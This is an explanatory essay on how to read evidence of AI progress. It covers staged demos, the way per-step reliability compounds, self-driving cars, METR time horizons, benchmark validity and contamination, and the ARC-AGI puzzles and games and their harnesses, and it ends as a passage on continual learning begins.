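Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model does badly on most of them. Google's staff gave the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, but the video presents the exchange as a live spoken conversation, in which a person draws a duck, moves cups around and makes hand gestures while a voice responds at once. For rock, paper, scissors, Google's own write-up shows that staff gave the model three pictures of hands together, with a hint that it was a game. A note under the video mentioned shortened answers and reduced delays, but not the stills or the typed hints. Outsiders could not check any of it, because Google had not yet released that version of the model. The day after the launch, shares in Google's parent company rose about 5%.

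Gemini named a well-known game from three selected pictures and a hint. That was a respectable result for 2023, though a much smaller one than the video implied. Very little science was missing for what the video appeared to show, and in May 2024 both Google and OpenAI showed assistants that responded aloud to live video. People who believed the video were therefore wrong about Gemini but roughly right about what was coming. They couldn't have learned what was coming from the video, because it would have looked the same if live conversation had been ten years away.

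The ImageNet result of 2012 also does well on these questions. The organisers chose the photographs and kept the answers to the test images secret. Each team had to label 100,000 images, so a few lucky guesses could barely affect the score. Nobody corrected the network's answers along the way. Krizhevsky released his code, and other groups soon matched and then improved on the result. The result is almost as impressive when described neutrally: the network's five guesses for each image included the right label about 85% of the time.

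What remained to be done depended on the goal. Labelling photographs better mostly took deeper networks and better training, and the error rate fell by three quarters in three years. Answering Brooks's questions about the people in the park required systems that had also learned from text, and in 2012 nobody knew how to build one that worked.

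## From one success to dependable performance

An error rate of 15%, like that of the 2012 ImageNet network, is good enough for sorting a photo collection, but a self-driving car that misidentified 15% of the objects around it would soon crash. How reliable a system needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be and on how many things the system has to get right in a row.

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of completing the whole job is

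p^n

If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 90% chance of completing a 10-step job and only about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step job. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it can fail at only about one step in 10,000. A system that looks excellent at each step may therefore have to become a hundred times more reliable before anyone can leave it to do the job unsupervised.

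### LeCun's argument and the reply to it

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to LLMs in his 2023 lectures. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues from. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

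The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a wrong token. A model that makes a calculation error may detect a few lines later that the totals disagree, and go back to correct it. Reinforcement learning encourages this because it rewards attempts that end correctly, including those with errors that were corrected along the way. Programming agents also run their code and read the error messages. If a system catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

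The formula also assumes that the risk is the same at every token. Most tokens in a long answer are almost determined by the tokens before them, and the risk is concentrated in a few decisions, such as which method to try. Doubling the length of an answer doesn't necessarily double the number of those decisions.

The strong form of LeCun's argument has not held up. Models now write tens of thousands of tokens while working on a hard problem. A model that never fixed its mistakes could make only about one fatal mistake per 140,000 tokens if it were to get half of its 100,000-token answers right. It is much more likely that models make mistakes more often than that and fix most of them.

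But repair only works if something reveals the mistake. A failed test reveals a software bug, while a bad legal strategy may look fine until the case is lost. A model that checks its own work can also miss an error for the same reason it made the error.

### Self-driving cars since 1995

Self-driving cars show how far a first success can be from dependable performance. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego while a computer steered for about 98% of the 2,849 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and brake themselves and steered the remaining 50 or so miles, and most of the route was highway. A car that needs a person for one mile in fifty needs a person at the wheel all the time. American drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, average roughly one death for every 80 million miles.

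DARPA, the US military's research agency, then organised races for driverless cars. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the winner of a desert race of about 140 miles, but no vehicle got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's came first. In 2007 six finished a race through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own driverless car project in 2009.

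Technology and car companies then made confident forecasts that did not come true on time. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

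Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, offered an explanation in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first "nine" of reliability. Reaching 99% adds a second nine and 99.9% a third, and Karpathy thought each nine takes about the same amount of work. He recalled that a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014 had made him think the technology was very close.

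Karpathy's rule is a practitioner's estimate, not a measured law, but there is good reason to expect something like it. Each nine removes 90% of the remaining failures. The rest are rarer and more varied, so engineers have to drive about ten times as far to see the same number of them. The improvement also becomes harder to notice. Anyone would notice a car improving from 90% to 99%, but hardly any passenger would ride often enough to notice the change from 99.99% to 99.999%.

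Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Waymo now offers rides to anyone with its app in more than ten American cities. Its cars were covering over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its figures imply about 185 injury-causing crashes, or one per 1.5 million miles, compared with over 1,000 for human drivers.

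The company made these comparisons itself, and they cover the cities where it chose to operate, but the difference is far too large to be due to luck. The comparisons measure safety, which is only part of dependability, since a car can avoid crashes by stopping and waiting for help.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked many intersections. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm the decision first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. In December it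 also recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars, roughly its whole fleet at the time, because some had driven past stopped school buses.

Waymo's published crash figures leave out how often its cars need human help. Brooks considers this rate the key number because it will determine whether the service makes money. A rare failure can also be ruinous. A car from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about it. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed the company a year later.

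### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, when optimism about cars was near its height, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most took the form "no earlier than" a given year. He based them on the view that research ideas, publicity, large-scale deployment and changes to the economy move at very different speeds, and that people confuse them. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

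That is fair for much of the list, but he made an important mistake in the other direction on self-driving taxis. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of a major American city, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that seem to have come early but depend on undisclosed human help. The power cut shows that this worry is reasonable. But passengers can already take these rides with nobody in the driver's seat, so it makes more sense to count the forecast as wrong by about eight years.

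Brooks's record on AI research is harder to score. He predicted that the next big thing after deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. LLMs became famous in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from 2017. Brooks takes credit for the date but admits he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs. Even that credit is a little generous, since LLMs are themselves a product of deep learning.

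Brooks also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would expand its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times after eight years and 582 times after sixteen. He is usually right that working technology spreads slowly, but once it becomes dependable it can spread very fast. For the decade to 2036, he expects companies to surround LLMs with mechanisms that keep the models "boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet. If he is right, much of the reliability will have to come from outside the model.

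### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models' progress on long tasks by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure. They timed skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

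METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates the horizon. For each task, METR takes the average time that people needed when they succeeded. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and a stricter version uses 80%. The people had little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less.

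Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

The reliability of a model with a 27-hour horizon depends on how its failures are distributed. The simplest assumption is that the model is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour of a task, which gives the compounding formula again, with hours as steps. Its chance of completing a t-hour task is then 0.5^(t/27), which is 80% for a task of 8.7 hours and 99% for one of 23 minutes.

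Measured horizons drop more steeply than this. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports them, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%. METR's curve has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a b of about 0.8. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same b, its horizons would be much shorter than the constant-rate formula suggests:

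| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | Curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | about 5 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | about 6 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation because METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance "at all". He was writing about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

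Marcus is right about what the graph leaves out, but reliability has been improving too. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. If failures occur at a constant rate during a task, doubling the horizon halves the chance of failing at any short task. Dividing that chance by ten, which adds one of Karpathy's nines, takes about 3.3 doublings, or almost exactly a year at the present pace. Nobody knows whether the pace will last, or whether it holds at the 99% level.

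The individual horizon estimates are also rough. In its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In January Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but by March thought that much too conservative. The January forecast turned out to be close to November's 27 hours, though that figure came from different tasks. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

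### Work outside the test

The tasks in METR's main collection have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports results on the company's own research tasks, which are messier. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

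These figures fit poorly with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, agents that succeed at 46% of tasks of one length should succeed at about 21% of tasks twice as long, since each is like doing two of the shorter tasks in a row. The agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

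Naam uses such figures to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 times and 41 times shorter, respectively, than the benchmarks would suggest. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so the same task counts as shorter inside the company. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which is still large, and messy instructions and stricter standards probably account for much of it.

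*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that scored highest on its index, which combines benchmark scores.

### The same question, asked repeatedly

A score from a single try doesn't show whether a model would get the same questions right again. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly. Over three tries, it will get about 86% of them right every time if its errors fall at random, but 95% if it always fails the same questions.

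Repeated trials help distinguish an erratic model from one that cannot answer certain questions at all. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on 226 questions about satellite images, asking each question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on 13. Its average accuracy was about 89%. If its errors had been random, it would have been right all three times on about 158 questions and wrong all three times on perhaps one. GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-ranked model, was inconsistent on 100 questions.

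METR found a similar pattern on longer work. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore largely reflected differences between tasks rather than an even chance of success on each one.

If a model's failures are random and there is a way to check its answers, running it several times and keeping an answer that passes is enough to make the system dependable. This doesn't help with tasks the model fails every time. A company that knows which tasks those are can give them to people, much as Waymo does with dark traffic lights, which makes the service more dependable but doesn't make the model more capable.

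### A missing idea, or more of the same work?

Unreliability alone does not show that a scientific advance is missing. A passenger on either the 1995 trip or Karpathy's ride in about 2014 would have seen a car that drove itself nearly all the time, but the two cars needed different kinds of further work. In 1995 nobody knew how to make a computer recognise pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones dependably in a busy street. The methods that eventually worked grew out of the deep learning of the 2010s, so improving the 1995 steering program would never have been enough to produce a Waymo. By the time of Karpathy's ride, most of the necessary ideas existed. The work since then has largely been collecting rare cases, improving sensors and testing, though Waymo also adopted newer kinds of neural network.

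Repeated failure at the same task suggests more strongly than a single failure that a model lacks the ability to do it, but it doesn't necessarily mean that something basic is missing. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks that took people around two hours. Little more than a year later, the best public models had horizons more than ten times as long, so they must be able to do many of the tasks that had defeated GPT-5 every time. As far as outsiders can tell, the gains came mostly from more and better training of the same general kind.

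A missing idea is more likely to be needed for work that nobody can check quickly. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has made models dependable fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score millions of attempts. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

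## Checking whether a test measures the ability it is named for

People who design benchmarks, like people who train models, need tasks that a computer can score. So they choose tasks that stand in for a broader ability, such as reasoning or medical judgement, and often name the benchmark after that ability. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A written driving exam can be a valid test of whether people know the rules of the road, but not of whether they can park.

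For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract abilities, such as reasoning, whose definitions are vague or disputed, and only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Many published rankings could therefore be partly due to chance, and even where they aren't, it is often unclear what the top-ranked model is better at.

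### Undeserved high scores

The most obvious way to get an undeserved high score is to have seen the answers. LLMs are trained on text that includes many benchmarks and their solutions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI tested for this by writing over 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, so they had probably memorised some of the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both, which means their scores were mostly genuine.

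A system can also score well by using a shortcut. One well-known test of language understanding gives a pair of sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 researchers trained a simple program that was given only the second sentence, and it got 67% right, about twice what guessing would achieve. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues without meaning to. For instance, they often used words like "nobody" to write a contradiction.

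Developers can optimize for a test without having its questions, by training on thousands of similar questions or by trying many configurations and publishing the best result. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call the second practice "benchmaxxing". It also reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal version rather than the released one.

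Even a legitimate score can mislead if the test's name is broader than its content. A high score on a multiple-choice medical exam is evidence that a model has a lot of medical knowledge, but the exam doesn't test whether it can examine a patient. Toby Walsh made a similar point about ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. He said the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, and that no single test is ever likely to cover everything "general" implies.

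### A disputed failure

A low score can also understate a model's ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle that requires its answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and made the puzzles steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less working,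 although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the correct method hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had fundamental limits.

Alex Lawsen of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy soon replied, in a comment that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. The shortest solution for n discs takes

2^n − 1

moves, so 15 discs need 32,767 moves, and a model would run out of room before it had written them all down. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution at all, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also found that models did well when asked for a short program that would produce the moves. Lawsen later explained that the comment had started as a joke and contained mistakes of its own.

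Lack of room to write out the moves can't explain every failure, because models were already failing at ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. But a solver that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 only about 36% of the time. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere if they had to write out every move. A Spanish team repeated the experiments in July 2025. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the team had removed the impossible versions. The river-crossing failure was therefore largely due to an error in the test. The Tower of Hanoi failure was real, but it probably showed only that the models couldn't carry out a long procedure without a mistake, which is much less than Apple's title suggested.

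### What the ARC-AGI tests contain

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI series of tests has produced both kinds of error. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to expose systems that relied on memorised patterns. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. The rule might make shapes fall as if under gravity, or remove everything but the largest shape. Rules differ from task to task and require only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting.

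ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, but its tasks combined several rules or gave symbols a meaning. A task might include a key that assigns colours to shapes by how many holes they have. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. In one, the player has to discover that one button turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's own paper, says the games test whether a player can explore, build a model of how things work, choose a goal and plan.

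| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Scores of people tested | 97% and 98% (two people) | 60% on average | about 48% on average (estimate) |
| Early AI scores | up to about 20% before 2024 | 3% (April 2025) | under 1% (March 2026) |
| Best AI score by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

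The last column is on a different scale from the others because ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, if a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

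ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread. The foundation gave each candidate game to ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them finished, which doesn't show that a typical person can solve them all. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July newsletter article, that people reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Similarly, at least two people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, but the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

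### How the grid puzzles fell

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years, even though models grew enormously. They then rose quickly until OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% in December 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 stayed low for a much shorter time. The released version of o3 scored 3% in April 2025. By the end of that year, the best commercial model scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025), and a purpose-built system using Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026.

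Some of this rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize sends models the grids as numbers, without telling them which colour each number stands for. Gemini 3 still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working, which are the correct colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, though they cannot tell whether Google intended this or how much it helped.

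The test questions were secret, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers, but a developer can still train a model on similar puzzles. The developer has a model invent and solve the puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough for almost any new one to resemble something in training. The model then needs much less ability to deal with unfamiliar puzzles.

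Very small networks provide further evidence that a high score on the grids doesn't require general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that researchers trained only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one chip. The network scored about the same as o3, though on the public puzzles rather than the secret ones. It can't hold a conversation or write a program. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the second version does require something more.

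The same score can therefore mean different things for different systems. Cognizant's result shows that a specialised network can learn this kind of puzzle. o3's success was more surprising because it is a general-purpose model, even though OpenAI had trained it on the published examples.

### Why the first scores on the games were so low

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored below 1%. ARC Prize's staff then studied 160 recorded games by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually noticed what a button did but failed to work out what it was for. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character.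 The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Someone who looked only at the first level would have concluded that it understood the game.

These looked like failures to learn, but the software running the test caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's software deleted GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and short notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

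OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces older parts of a long record with a summary. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. That score is below the estimated 48% for the average tester, so the model did have a weakness, but a much smaller one than its official score of 7.8% suggested.

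This result also led to a misleading comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from a secret set that is harder for both people and machines.

Letting developers choose the harness is risky because the harness can supply part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one for a few of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The first result shows that the model could see the board and press the right buttons once people had supplied a suitable strategy, so those people deserve part of the credit for the 97.1%. The Decoder reports that Chollet's answer was to forbid harnesses that contain knowledge of the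 benchmark and to allow general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In ARC Prize's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which handle memory differently. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction to condense earlier context.

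The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% mixes scores from the two harnesses. TNW admits it made this mistake in its launch coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Astra's score on the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the harness also tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. The adapter seems fairer for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because it lets Astra keep its thoughts from one move to the next, as people do. Even 62.7% on the secret games is probably better than the average person would score, since testers averaged about 48% on the easier public ones.

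ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, so it makes little difference that OpenAI advertised the best score. The 96.7% came from a run with reasoning effort set to "none", which would have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that a fuller record of the game accounted for much of the improvement.

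Astra's efficiency was the bigger surprise. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it beat the median person on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't make the comparison easier for Astra. But the median is a lower standard than the human baseline used at launch, which was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

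ARC Prize's staff found that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. They admit they had expected the efficiency gap between people and AI to remain, with a model that might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person.

Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

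Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 also used the adapter. The games still separate weaker models that have similar scores on the grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. The games therefore measure something that the grid puzzles do not, even if part of the difference comes from the harnesses.

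### A new ability or a small world?

In late 2025 ARC Prize said that ARC-AGI-3 would probably require new ideas, and that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce major innovations were still science fiction. At the test's launch, Semafor reported Chollet as saying that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months. On the most optimistic reading, AI has gained an ability that seemed to need a scientific advance, and people should expect it to gain other supposedly missing abilities just as suddenly.

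Astra's behaviour gives this reading some support, because it looks like building a model of an unfamiliar world and correcting it. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added parts for fighting guards and predicting their patrols as it met them.

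Critics reply that companies always beat such benchmarks by training on large numbers of similar games, so the test games are no longer unfamiliar. ARC Prize had the same worry and deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones. OpenAI has not published a list of the games Astra trained on, so outsiders can't check whether they resembled the secret ones. The results of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, announced on 4 December, show how much preparation can raise scores. According to Faisal, the company Tufa Labs won the games contest with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs without an internet connection. In a small preview contest a year earlier, with different games, it had won with 12.58%.

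Training on similar games could still give a model real ability. By practising on thousands of invented games, it might learn how to approach any small game. That would be a useful general skill, though a narrower one than the name ARC-AGI suggests.

The games are a narrow test because they leave out much of what an employee has to deal with in a new job, such as vague goals, other people and results that may take months to appear. Besides having fixed rules and closed goals, the games allow at most seven kinds of action, and nothing changes until the player moves. Most take only minutes. For similar reasons, ARC Prize does not treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

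Other results also suggest that the skill doesn't carry over to everything. TNW reports that on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored the same as the model it replaced. In *AI #197*, thezvi found GPT-6.2 intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, although it had just scored 100% on the games.

The evidence supports a limited version of the optimistic reading. LLM-based systems can now work out the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people, which nobody had shown before 2026. The results provide very little evidence about whether the same systems can learn in a world that is larger, noisier and slower to respond.

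### What a result needs before it counts

A failure is evidence of a missing advance only after testers have ruled out ordinary explanations. They need to check that every item has a solution, which Apple did not do with its river-crossing puzzles. They should also give the model at least as much memory and room to work as the people it is compared with, and try the best general-purpose settings available. If models from several companies still fail, even after another round of larger training, a missing idea becomes a more likely explanation. GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% met only the first of these conditions, that every item has a solution. The view quoted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that AGI cannot have arrived while the benchmark is unsolved, holds only if the low scores reflect the models' abilities.

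Success on a test shows that somebody has made the advance only if the items are new in kind as well as secret. A small program built for the test should fail it, since otherwise preparation alone may be enough to pass. The improvement should also appear on a second test of the same ability with a different format. For example, if ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model learns unfamiliar systems, a model that does well on it should also learn unfamiliar office software quickly.

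Someone also has to say in advance which idea is missing and why known methods will fail without it. ARC Prize named the abilities its games would require and predicted that models would lack them, which is more than most benchmark designers do. But it didn't specify the new ideas it expected, so when Astra succeeded, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had found a new idea or had trained a better model in the usual way.

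## Checking for missing advances: learning from little experience and on the job

GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC Prize's games about as efficiently as people do, but it kept nothing it had learned once a run ended. A new employee, by contrast, remembers what they learn and is far more useful after six months than in the first week. Researchers call this ability continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what one knew before. They also criticise current systems for poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM is trained on.

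The first missing ability on Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's list is continual learning. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had solved it yet. He also listed better memory, context that holds only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He thought AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, though he was sure that large models would be a key component. Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, reports that Hassabis later added consistency, because models that win olympiad medals still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. Continual learning, memory and efficient context overlap, since all three depend on deciding what to keep from experience and finding it again when it is needed.

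### How new training erases old

The obvious way to make an LLM learn on the job is to keep training it, but this leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old knowledge and skills as it learns new ones.

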